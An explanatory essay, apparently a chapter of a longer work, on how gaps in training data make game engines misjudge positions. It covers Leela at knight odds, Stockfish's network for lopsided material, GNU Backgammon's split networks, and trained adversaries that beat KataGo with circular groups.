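Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the chess engine Komodo, told Pope (2019), in *Knight equals 48 pawns?*, that Leela soon started to lose pieces almost at random when one side began the game without a knight. This happened whichever side Leela played, but was more noticeable when it was a piece or more behind. More time didn't generally help, and he saw the same behaviour with a couple of different networks. He doubted that Leela could give a knight to a player rated 1400 and win, while Komodo could give a knight to grandmasters in fast games.

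Leela played well at smaller handicaps, such as a pawn and one or two moves. Kaufman thought its win probabilities in the opening looked reasonable up to about 99%, roughly its estimate for the side with an extra knight. The blunders were common when its own chances were below about 2% and less common at around 5%.

H G Muller explained this by saturation, the flattening of a bounded score near its limits. Suppose that one extra knight gives a 99% chance of winning, or odds of 99 to 1, and that each further knight multiplies the odds by 99 again:

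| Knights ahead | Win probability | Cost of losing one knight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 49 percentage points |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.01 points |

The same figures apply in reverse to the side that is behind. A player who is a knight down has a 1% chance of winning, and losing a second knight lowers that by less than one percentage point. If the network's values are off by about a point from one position to the next, the search can no longer separate blunders from good moves. Muller added that the training labels did not distinguish quick wins from slow ones, so they did not train Leela to favor the larger advantage.

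Robert Pope blamed Leela's lack of training experience with a full board and a large material difference. Pope thought Leela sometimes threw away one of three queens for the same reason, because it had seldom had three. Pope compared this to fitting a line to inputs between −1 and 1 and then using it to predict the value at 4. Muller replied that Leela must have lost knights constantly in its early games to learn that a knight is worth about three pawns. A network that had learned this, Muller argued, would apply it in the opening too. However, the early games leave the training data as training goes on, as they did in Braun's program.

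### What each explanation predicts

If saturation causes the blunders, they should depend on the win probability and not on how familiar the board is. Leela should play just as aimlessly in a common endgame that it is certain to win. More training games with the same labels should not help, but labels that distinguish between wins should. Uri Blass proposed one such label in the same discussion, for a game won after n moves:

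max(0.9, 1 − 0.0001n)

A win in 30 moves would then count as 0.997 and a win in 200 as 0.98.

If missing training data causes the blunders, their frequency should depend on the kind of position. Engines should blunder with unfamiliar material even when the predicted win probability is 50%, but not in familiar endgames, even at 99.9%. Training on more games with unequal material should reduce the blunders without any change to the labels.

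Missing data explains Laskos's results better than saturation does, because Leela lost strength in games that began level. Kaufman's observations partly fit saturation, since the blunders became rarer as the win probability moved away from zero. But by the arithmetic above, losing a knight at a win probability of 5% lowers it by almost five points. If ordinary noise in the values were large enough to hide that drop, Leela would hardly have played well in normal openings. So the values were probably less reliable at knight odds than elsewhere, and saturation made the consequences worse.

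Kaufman also estimated that two extra knights would convert from a win probability to about +5 or +6 pawns, instead of +7 or +8. The formula alone doesn't explain the lower score, because reversing it would then recover the full value. Either the network had too few examples to learn the second knight's value, or a second knight hardly changed the results of its training games because one extra knight was already enough to win.

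Corbit (2020), in *Fixing the LC0 imbalance defect*, suggested training Leela on tournament games, which often begin from unbalanced openings. Dietrich Kappe replied, without giving figures, that there were too few such games and that several Leela training runs had already tried special openings and starting positions without apparent benefit. Those runs are only slight evidence against the missing-data explanation, because an opening can be unbalanced without either side being a whole piece down.

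Leela's labels also come from games between equal opponents. A 1% chance of winning may be exactly right when Leela starts a knight down against itself, but it is far too low against a player rated 1400, who will probably lose a knight's worth of material in return. An evaluator can therefore be perfectly calibrated on self-play and still be of little use for choosing moves against weaker players.

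### Playing odds without new training data

In March 2024, Leela played a knight-odds match against grandmaster David Navara. Leela used a strong regular network with Contempt, a setting that makes the search assume a weaker opponent, according to Leela Chess Zero's *leela vs gm joel benjamin* (2025). In the early online results that grandmaster Matthew Sadler collected, Leela scored 1,034.5 points from 1,123 games (92%) without its b1 knight, against opponents with an average rating of 2389.

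That is much better than losing to players rated 1400, and the developers had not trained the network on odds games. The networks of 2024 were also much stronger than those of 2019, so Contempt doesn't explain all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that Leela didn't need examples of knight odds games to play them well.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that, with regular networks and Contempt, Leela's play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. It was especially poor without bishops. Leela seemed to play as if the bishops were still on the board, and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created.

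Missing data can explain why bishops matter more than other pieces of similar value. In ordinary games, the pawns and bishops develop together, so a network could learn to judge a pawn structure without checking whether the bishop that normally protects it is there. Saturation can't easily explain the difference between bishops and other pieces, because it depends only on the win probability. The developers gave no measurements, so this difference remains an impression from watching the games.

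### Networks trained on odds games

Volunteers then began to fine-tune Leela's networks, that is, to continue training an existing network on new data. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first results. The training games were knight-odds games between Leela with Contempt and an engine that imitated strong human players. In an unofficial 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, the new network scored 83% of the points (14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses), with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Komodo Dragon, a later version of Komodo, had scored 33% in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters (3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses).

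Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, lost a knight-odds match to Leela in 2025, as The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported. The next two rows of the table come from Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and the last from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026):

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Type of game | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
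| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drawn match |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | Blitz | 14–20 |

Each player has a minute or two in bullet games and a few minutes in blitz. Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge at its longer time limit of three minutes each plus a second per move. Kaufman expected Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute.

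Fine-tuning changed the labels as well as the positions, so these results can't be read simply as a coverage gap closing. The side without a knight nearly always loses in self-play but often wins against a human-like opponent, so the correct value of the same position for that side is much higher in the new data. Two networks, one trained on each dataset, should therefore disagree about the position even if each has perfect coverage of its own data.

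The new labels also remove most of the saturation. Leela's developers estimate that one point of material is worth roughly 70 Elo at odds, so a knight, at three points, is worth about 210. If Leela has an 80% chance against a human-like opponent and then loses another knight, its chance falls to about 54%, a drop of 26 percentage points, compared with less than one in the earlier table. A search can easily detect a blunder of that size even if the network's values are fairly noisy.

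Fine-tuning also teaches the network the mistakes people tend to make. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the volunteers used between 100,000 and 500,000 games for various networks. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the games, explained in the same discussion that the two players never swap colours. The network learns strong odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so the search can look for moves that a human opponent is likely to miss.

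The odds bots' search has also changed. An ordinary tree search gradually concentrates on the opponent's best reply. The method from *Search-contempt* stops adjusting the opponent's move frequencies after a certain point, so the simulated opponent still sometimes makes mistakes. Kaufman called this a major boost in strength when the odds bots adopted it in February 2025. He also maintained an opening book for each handicap and tuned the settings by hand.

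*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) shows how much Leela relies on its opponents' mistakes when it plays without a rook. The chess site Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's analysis. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. Winners tend to have high accuracy anyway, so the figures don't prove that 97% was necessary, but they fit the account of the games, in which Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close.

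The network for multiple missing pieces was trained only on games in which White was the stronger player. To use it for Black, the developers needed a special version of the program that swaps the colours before the network evaluates the board. They evidently did not trust its evaluations with the colours reversed. The gap in its training data may be the reason, or the network may have learned to evaluate positions as if Black would make human mistakes.

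Other results suggest that the networks don't need examples of every imbalance. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (Kaufman, November 2024) reports that a network trained for rook odds was not much stronger at rook odds than the knight-odds network. The queen-for-knight bot never had its own network. It used one trained for rook odds and still scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong players. If the improvement came mainly from training on the exact imbalance, networks trained on a different one should have done much worse.

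The volunteers choose between networks mainly by playing them against human-like opponents. These tests are suited to building a good odds player, but a network can score well on them as much by setting traps as by evaluating unequal positions accurately.

### Stockfish's material threshold

Stockfish's developers began treating positions with very unequal material separately in August 2020, the month they added the NNUE network. MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, restricted the network to positions with fairly balanced material and sent the rest to the hand-written evaluation. The stated reason was that on most hardware the network was slower than the hand-written evaluation, which could stop after a rough count when one side was far ahead.

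Positions whose outcome is already clear are common in the search tree, so a special evaluator that handles them faster gives the engine more time for positions that are still undecided.

The change scored 560 wins and 400 losses in 3,168 short games, a gain of about 18 Elo, and 287 wins and 183 losses in 3,200 longer games, a gain of about 11 Elo. These figures probably exaggerate the true gains, because Stockfish's testing system stops a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and the results of tests that stop early tend to be lucky.

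A faster evaluator and a more accurate one would both win more games, so the test doesn't show whether the network was also bad at lopsided positions. Birchfield (2021), in *Are hybrid approaches stronger than pure nnue?*, thought that networks had weak points where the old evaluation did better. One reply attributed the gain to speed alone. Daniel Shawul said that NNUE networks seemed to have trouble learning when to scale down a material advantage, for instance with opposite-coloured bishops or when the only bishop is the wrong colour to help a pawn promote. Blass worried instead that the quick evaluation would prevent Stockfish from ever recognising some fortresses as draws.

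A change made in May 2021 suggests that the network's accuracy was not the problem near the threshold. Next Chess Move's *Do not use lazy evaluation inside NNUE* explains that the developers raised the threshold from 682 to 800 in Stockfish's internal units, so that the network evaluated some positions previously left to the hand-written formula. They also removed a shortcut that had used the piece-square term on its own. The engine became slower but did not lose strength in tests of 26,280 and 20,592 games, and the developers concluded that better evaluation made up for the lost speed. If the network had been badly wrong just beyond the old threshold, the change should have weakened the engine. These results don't show whether the network is accurate at much larger leads, such as three queens.

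Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* says that by July 2023 Stockfish used its hand-written evaluation only for positions that were nearly decided by material, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracies. In three matches of 100,000 games each, the version without it was weaker by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo. The developers accepted the loss because the old code made up about a quarter of the program. They added that removing it might lead somebody to develop a faster, less accurate network for certain positions.

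### A network for lopsided positions only

Stockfish added that network in January 2024. *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev* (Bandihole, 2024) reproduces the note by the network's developer, Linmiao Xu, who credits the idea to a contributor called mstembera. The network's first layer had only 128 outputs, far fewer than the main network's. Xu trained it from scratch, only on positions with a material difference above 1,000 in internal units. Stockfish used it when the difference was above 1,100 and the main network otherwise, so the small network evaluated only positions within its training range.

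Xu also had the small network evaluate every position, balanced or not, in games against a network of the same size trained on standard data. The small network lost by 318 ± 2 Elo, which means it scored about 14%. Both engines searched 25,000 positions per move, so the loss was not due to a difference in speed or size.

The training data account for the 318 Elo difference. The small network was trained on positions where one side is well ahead in material, which most networks' data lack, but not on the roughly equal positions that most networks' data cover. Games begin with equal material, so the network had to choose moves by evaluating positions unlike its training data until one side was well ahead, by which time it was usually losing. This is the most direct measurement in either engine of how much missing training data can weaken play. The two datasets may also have differed in size,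 but only a very large difference in size would account for 318 Elo.

The deficit is not evidence that the network performs poorly in its intended role, because Stockfish's developers never planned to use it on balanced positions. It also does not show how well the standard network judged lopsided positions. To test that, Xu would have had to use each network only above the threshold, with the same main network below it, and the note reports no such test.

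In its intended role, the small network gained 1.97 Elo in short games and 2.04 in longer ones, about as much as Stockfish had lost by giving up the hand-written evaluation. Jouni Uski, a user who tried the new version, found no change in speed on the standard benchmark, but in won positions it searched 200–300% more positions per second. Uski also found the new version worse at solving test positions and finding checkmates. The release notes for Stockfish 16.1 describe the small network as a way to evaluate easily decided positions quickly.

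Stockfish's developers then used it more. In May 2024, Xu lowered the threshold after automatic tuning (*Dev Builds » 20240521-2006*). In June, Xu made the threshold fall further as pawns left the board, and combined this with a second evaluation in some cases (*Dev Builds » 20240601-1756*). Both changes passed their tests.

By 2025 the rule for choosing a network was simpler. In a copy of the code for Stockfish from that year, m is the material difference and s is the small network's score:

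- if |m| ≤ 962, use the main network
- if |m| > 962 and |s| ≥ 236, use s
- if |m| > 962 and |s| < 236, discard s and use the main network

The last line is a safeguard. If one side is far ahead in material but the small network returns a nearly even score, the position is unusual, and the engine takes extra time to compute a better evaluation.

The safeguard runs only when the small network's score is close to 0, so it is less likely to catch large mistakes than small ones. For example, White may be a rook and a knight ahead in a fortress where the correct score is 0. If the small network returns 100, which is not far off, the engine runs the main network as well, but if it returns 700, the engine uses that score unchecked.

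### The small network's removal

In May 2026, anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*, removed the small network. The version without it had failed both of its tests, which were meant to show that it was no weaker. It won 8,492 and lost 8,795 of 33,696 short games, and won 99,181 and lost 99,760 of 386,998 very long ones. Here are the main changes side by side, with Elo differences worked out from the game counts where the developers gave none:

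| Date | What happened to lopsided positions | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Hand-written evaluation took them over | +18 short, +11 long |
| July 2023 | Hand-written evaluation removed | −1.7 to −2.4 |
| January 2024 | Small network took them over | +2.0 short, +2.0 long |
| May 2026 | Small network removed | −3.1 short, −0.5 very long |

The developers accepted the loss to avoid training two networks and maintaining two designs. The designs differed because the main network had gained new kinds of input and the small one had not.

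Without the small network, the engine searched about 2.5% fewer positions per second on anematode's computer, but it evaluated lopsided positions with a better network. According to anematode, such a slowdown would normally weaken the engine more than the tests showed, even in very long games, so the better evaluation must have made up part of the loss. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on how much a 2.5% slowdown weakens the engine, which anematode did not measure separately. A match in which both versions searched the same number of positions per move, like Xu's in 2024, would have removed the effect of speed.

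Even then, the networks would differ in more than their training data. The small network had fewer parameters and older inputs than the main one, and it had trained only on lopsided positions. Any of these differences could explain its lower quality, though its coverage of lopsided positions was, if anything, better.

The safeguard failed in one of the very long games, where the version with the small network seemed to misjudge a fortress. The material difference was above the threshold, so the small network evaluated every position in the fortress. It had been trained entirely on lopsided positions, but the side with more material presumably won almost every time in that data, so the data could contain very few fortresses.

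Within a week, Nurnberg (2026, *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944*) deleted the material count from the code because nothing used it any more. According to the announcement of Stockfish 19, retiring the small second network made the engine stronger in positions where that network had underperformed. This is compatible with the failed tests, because they measured strength over whole games and included the loss of speed.

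### Separate networks in backgammon

Backgammon programmers had divided evaluators by type of position long before. The open-source program GNU Backgammon used one network for races, in which the two sides have passed each other and can no longer interfere, and another for contact positions, in which they still can. Johansen (2003), in *GNU Backgammon overview/background*, recalls that early versions of the two networks gave inconsistent evaluations. As a result, the program sometimes failed to break contact when it was ahead in the race, even though it needed a race.

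A search compares scores from both networks as if they were on one scale. Suppose two moves are equally good, but one leads to a race and the other keeps contact. If the contact network overestimates its positions by 0.2 points, the program keeps contact every time. The program can make this systematic mistake at the boundary even if each network has a small average error on its own positions. Stockfish's material threshold created the same kind of boundary.

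An attempt to add a third network, for positions with long blockades or with several checkers held far back, made matters worse. A game could move back and forth between this class and ordinary contact, so the program crossed the boundary repeatedly. In *Training neural nets*, pepster (2002), who trained the networks, describes dropping the division and eventually solving the problem by giving the contact network better training data. Another participant in that discussion mentioned a scheme that blends two networks' outputs near a boundary, which avoids sudden jumps but usually requires evaluating both.

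In late 2001 the same programmer tried a different division and gave "crashed" positions their own network. *evaluating crashed network* (2012), after a correction from a reader, defines these as positions in which a player has most checkers on the last two points of the board and very little flexibility left. This boundary caused less trouble because a game seldom goes from crashed back to contact.

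The program improved a great deal. Johansen remembers that the improvement came from the contact network, and that the new network played crashed positions badly even though it specialised in them. Crashed positions accounted for 8% of evaluations and contact positions for 79%. Johansen thinks the contact network improved because it no longer had to use part of its capacity on crashed positions. If that is right, dividing an evaluator can improve it on the common kind of position without improving it on the rare kind.

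The crashed network still needed better data a decade later. Michel (2012), in *Alternative weights files and call for benchmarkers*, found that its training set was extremely one-sided for positions where one player is trying to contain a single enemy checker. Either player may be about to move in such positions, but the set had about 1,500 with the container to move and only about 30 with the runner to move.

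The selection method had probably caused this. The developers had collected positions in which a quick evaluation and a deeper one chose different moves. A container with many mobile checkers has more moves to choose from than a single runner, so the two evaluations have more chances to disagree. The method was designed to find the network's weaknesses, but it had left out nearly every position with the runner to move.

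Michel added 700–800 containment positions, and the network's total error in moving checkers on a benchmark fell about 4%, from 766 to the 730s. Michel later found that the benchmark for crashed positions was flawed, so the exact figure is doubtful. For the race network, Michel recalculated the labels and added copies of the positions with the other player to move. The network's direct choices improved only a little, but its choices improved a lot when it looked one turn ahead, which involves evaluating positions with the opponent to move.

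None of this protected the program from opponents who deliberately played strangely. In 2002, pepster wrote that the training data came from self-play and from games between programs and people, neither of which contained enough unusual positions. By repeatedly leaving single checkers exposed where a sensible player would not, a human could easily lead the networks into positions they judged badly.

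## Circular groups in Go

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, and it also wins by playing strangely. Its games revealed that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a closed ring. This weakness is unusually well documented because Wang and colleagues, KataGo's developer and other researchers later studied it.

### Stones, liberties and rings

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

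Sometimes a group bends around enemy stones and connects to itself, forming a ring. Tiny rings around a single eye appear in almost every game, but large rings are rare, and most are safe for other reasons. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated in early 2023 that a large ring that is not already safe occurs in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case appears only every few years and is reported in the Go news.

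Self-play does little to correct the scarcity of circular groups in the training data. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly scores a circular group as safe, neither side's search will favour moves that attack the group.

### How KataGo lost

In some of the games KataGo lost, its win estimate went from above 99% to a certain loss in wild swings rather than a single drop. The opponent's network had trained on many such games, and its win estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

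Wang and colleagues varied how much KataGo searched. A visit is one extension of the search tree, and the opponent always used 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | KataGo's losses |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so their figures could be off by more than ten points, and the difference between them may be due to chance. The fall from 97% is too large to be due to chance. Search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, which is impractical. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

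The opponent loses to amateurs who play ordinary moves. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it learned almost nothing except how to reach positions that KataGo misjudges.

People can learn to do the same. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move. The failure therefore doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves.

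The trained opponent did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This is more likely because it had learned how KataGo tends to play, and its search still predicted replies as if it were playing KataGo, than because those programs judge rings better. When Wu gave them test positions with rings, both misjudged them badly, as did a third program, MiniGo, but the opponent seldom got Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo into such positions during games.

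### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation begins with how KataGo's network handles information. Most of its layers are convolutions with 3×3 filters, like Leela's in 2018, so information moves only one point per layer. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could learn to pass running totals along the connected stones. Let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i. The message it passes to a connected neighbour j is then

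m(i → j) = ℓ(i) + Σ m(k → i)

where the sum runs over the other stones k connected to i. To get the total for the group, a stone adds its own liberties to all the messages it receives. (This leaves out a complication, which is that one empty point can touch two stones of the same group.)

In a line of 20 stones with three liberties, the messages start at the two ends and each liberty reaches each stone once, so the total is 3 at every stone. The method also works on a group that branches like a tree. If the same 20 stones form a ring, the counting has no end at which to stop. After 20 layers, the messages in each direction have gone all the way around, and the total is about 6. After 40 layers it is about 12. A ring that the opponent could capture in three moves then looks as safe as a group with 12 liberties.

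A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from. Wu argued that this would take more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and that training does little to favor it because the simple method works in more than 99.9% of games. As with the undetermined constant c in the one-input evaluator, both methods fit nearly all the data, and the network learns the easier one.

Wu tested part of this by editing positions. The misjudgement disappeared when a few changed stones broke the ring but left the enclosed group surrounded. This happened consistently across many positions, whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the inside or the outside. One objection had been that KataGo solves other problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo would be expected to solve them if the ring is the cause.

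Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values on two boards that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed on one and open on the other. The values were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate sets of values that cover the whole board) differed strongly. A later network that had trained on rings differed from the original in much the same channels. So the original network responded when the ring was closed, but apparently not in a way that led to the right evaluation.

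The edited positions establish that rings cause the errors. Double counting is one way they could, but none of this evidence shows that the network counts liberties by passing messages. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, even if the details were not. Some layers of KataGo's network combine information from the whole board in one step, which doesn't fit the explanation neatly. But a whole-board summary doesn't show which stones are connected to which, so it may not help much with a ring.

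In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), Wu later described another rule that fails on rings. Some eyes are false, which means the opponent can eventually force the group to fill them. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of its four diagonal points. But a ring can be safe with two eyes that fail this test, because the stones on either side of each eye are also connected the long way around. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and people also misjudge it at first. A network that relied on the rule of thumb would score a living ring as dead. Double counting causes the opposite error, making a dying ring look alive, so there may be several faulty shortcuts instead of one.

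### Convolution and self-play as causes

If convolutions caused the errors, a network without them should handle rings better. Wu said in 2023 that such a network might or might not do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one. Tseng and colleagues then trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network whose layers can directly relate any two points on the board. At 32,768 visits per move, it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

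The transformer still failed on rings. With 65,536 visits per move, it lost 78% of its games to a version of the opponent that had trained against it. Even the original opponent, which had trained only against KataGo and loses to amateurs, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, where information doesn't have far to travel.

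One reader of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, had suspected that convolutions caused the errors. The reader conceded that the transformer result counted against this, but noted that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. Architecture may still matter. The transformer had 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 15,000 for KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would learn to judge circular groups.

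A comparison from 2025 suggests that architecture affects how bad the failure is. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks of ten blocks each on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in three of the ten places. Both then played the original opponent from 24 positions that already contained a ring, with 30 games from each:

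| Network | Games lost | Squared error on rings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution only | 70% | 2.58 |
| Convolution and transformer | 24% | 1.07 |

The error compares the network's prediction of who will own the ring's points, from −1 to +1, with the actual owner. As with the tic-tac-toe values, a network that always output 0 would have an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was above 1, so its predictions tended to favour the wrong owner. The mixed network's average error was much lower, but still no lower than 1.

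After the transformer failed, self-play became the main suspected cause. Tseng and colleagues proposed that a program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself, which chooses moves the same way, explores too little and settles on a method of judging groups that its games never contradict. But Ju and colleagues trained the networks for this test on human games, without self-play, and the convolutional one failed badly. The networks were small, and a weak player can lose a difficult position for many reasons, but weakness alone does not easily explain an average error of 2.58.

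KataGo, the transformer and the human-trained network all had training data with hardly any large rings, and that scarcity is the explanation that fits all three cases. Convolution probably makes the wrong method easier to learn, and self-play is one way to end up with such data, but neither is necessary for the failure.

### Adding rings to the training data

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the beginnings of a ring. Players online contributed more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Such positions had probably been much rarer before the change. Within two months, Wu saw dramatic changes in the network's moves and values for many rings, and both were still improving with each new network. Some tactical situations were harder to learn than others.

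The original opponent soon began losing nearly all its games. Against a network from May 2023, it lost all 50 games when KataGo used only 32 visits per move, and won 119 of 2,050 (about 6%) when KataGo used 11. Further testing showed that the repair was incomplete.

The researchers then let the opponent resume training, now against the repaired networks:

| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's losses |
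|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained further | 65,536 | 56% |

The May 2023 results come from Wang and colleagues, and the later ones from Tseng and colleagues. The rows don't form a trend, because the opponents had different amounts of training and KataGo's search varied. But the December 2023 and May 2024 networks both lost more than half their games, despite having trained on rings for more than twice as long as the May 2023 network.

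The retrained opponents still won with rings. The one that beat the May 2024 network used a larger, more oblong ring than the original. KataGo had learned to judge the rings it was shown and others close to them, but not rings in general. Because of this improvement, finding errors took more computing power. Wang and colleagues used another 1,155 GPU-days of retraining to win 47% of games, more for each point of win rate than the original attack had needed. More search also helped the repaired network, which lost only 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

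Another of the opponents found a gap unrelated to circular groups. Many Go rule sets forbid a move that would recreate an earlier board position. In games against this opponent, the December 2023 network gave away two stones where it would normally recapture, but the rule blocked the recapture, and a group that had looked dead came back to life. KataGo lost 91% of these games at 512 visits per move, though it did better with more search. It lost even though its training games used the rule and the network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. In February 2024 the developers added positions of this kind to the training data as well.

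### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had prioritised the network's playing strength, and ring positions were a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues tried a larger share. They trained a KataGo network to beat the latest opponent, then trained the opponent to beat the new network, and repeated this for nine rounds. When the network was being trained, 18% of its games were against the opponent and the rest were self-play.

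With at least 16 visits per move, each new network usually beat all the earlier opponents as well as the latest. Tseng and colleagues attribute this lack of forgetting to the training data, which kept games from every previous round. In the online discussion of Wu's explanation, one participant had predicted that a network unable to recognise rings in general might learn to defend against them in the top left corner, then forget this when the opponent moved to the top right, and so on forever.

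The final network was still vulnerable to new opponents. It lost 42% of its games to the last opponent, even at 65,536 visits per move. The researchers also trained a separate opponent that had never met the intermediate networks, using less than 5% as much computation as the final network had taken. This opponent won 81% of games when the final network used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original opponent's success had carried over to high visit counts much more easily, so the nine rounds had helped.

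Every opponent in the nine rounds used some form of ring. The rings differed in size, location, and the stones inside them. A human player would find them all about equally easy to handle, but they were evidently different problems for the network.

### Too many kinds of ring

Wu said in the 2026 interview that this happens because there are too many kinds of ring to cover. Even without rings, a race between two groups to capture each other depends on how many liberties each has, whether they share any, how large their eyes are and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Ordinary self-play explores these combinations fairly well for ordinary groups. A ring can change the right answer, and the network seems to carry over little of what it learned from ordinary groups.

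As a rough illustration, if a ring position had ten such features with three possible settings each, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. KataGo's public training run, which began in 2020, had produced about 95 million games by July 2026. If 0.3% of those games had started from rings, there would be about 286,000 of them, or about five per combination. A network doesn't need an example of every combination if it learns the underlying principle. In Go Magic's interview, however, Wu says that people can often grasp the idea of a ring from a few examples, while KataGo's network needs to see enough variants to become mostly correct.

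If a developer adds training examples from a gap and then tests on similar examples, a good result shows that the network can represent the right values and that the added examples were a large enough share of the data to teach them. It doesn't show how much of the gap those examples covered. KataGo's perfect score against the original opponent in 2023 came from a test of this kind.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

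Wu said in March 2026 that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still called the underlying problem unsolved, because KataGo will misjudge some positions that have a large enough ring and the right combination of other features.

The networks have changed a lot since the last published attack, in 2024. KataGo's training site lists a larger design from May 2024, a strong network from March 2026 that used a new training method, and a still larger one from April 2026. In August 2026, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, KataGo released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often. These announcements include no results on rings. The new design may not fix the problem, since the earlier transformer failed, but the mixed network of Ju and colleagues gives some reason to expect improvement.

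Ratings can't settle the question, because the site calculates them from games between KataGo networks. Nothing in particular makes circular groups likely in those games, and the networks probably share many of the same errors.

People who use KataGo seem to think the problem is mostly fixed. In *Go Lives* (2026), the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that the most obvious ring attacks no longer work. Morse had just watched Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, and said that rings played no part in the result. Morse also suspected that KataGo has many other patterns of error. The ring became famous because it is easy for people to understand, and there is no reason to expect KataGo's other errors to be easy to understand too.

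Morse's impression and Wu's caution are compatible. Morse was describing known attacks, which resemble the positions added to the training data. The opponents that beat the repaired networks had trained against those networks for hundreds of GPU-days or more. Until somebody trains an opponent this way against a 2026 network, nobody will know how often that network would lose to it, and Wu's estimate is the best available evidence on how the network judges rings in general.

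### Meeting a ring by chance

Before the repair, the fault barely affected KataGo's results in normal play. If a dangerous ring appeared in one game in a thousand, and KataGo lost every such game when it would otherwise have won half of them, its score would fall by 0.05 percentage points, or about 0.35 Elo. Detecting a difference that small with any confidence would take roughly four million games. KataGo's site has recorded about two million rating games, spread over more than 900 networks. It is therefore unsurprising that the weakness went unexploited for years, even though professionals used the program every day.

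The trained opponent, by contrast, reached a misjudged ring in nearly every game.

Adding examples also affects the two situations differently. Suppose the evaluator misjudges a thousand equally common kinds of ring, and training corrects its errors on 990 of them. Someone who meets rings by chance now sees a misjudged one in about one game in 100,000, a hundredth as often as before. An opponent that looks for errors needs only one of the remaining ten kinds, and can aim for it in every game after finding it. The added training makes such a kind harder to find, but may do little to reduce the losses once the opponent finds one.

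Whether the network is good enough therefore depends on its use. The ten remaining kinds matter little to a player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, but anyone running a server that offered prizes for beating KataGo would have to assume that somebody would find one.

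## How search and optimisation lead into coverage gaps

An engine's own search can lead it into a coverage gap, even if no opponent is steering the game towards one. The search looks for the highest score, and a score can be high because the evaluator made a mistake.

### What search corrects and what it adds

Minimax search takes its scores from the ends of the lines it examines, so it can correct a wrong value nearer the start, such as the nine-point lead Shannon described halfway through a queen exchange. This helped to hide many wrong values in the program tested by Grupen and colleagues, which played tic-tac-toe perfectly.

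Search does not help if the evaluator also misevaluates the positions at the ends of the lines. In a fortress, every position the search can reach looks much like the current one. An engine that scores the current position at +7 will probably score the rest at about +7 too.

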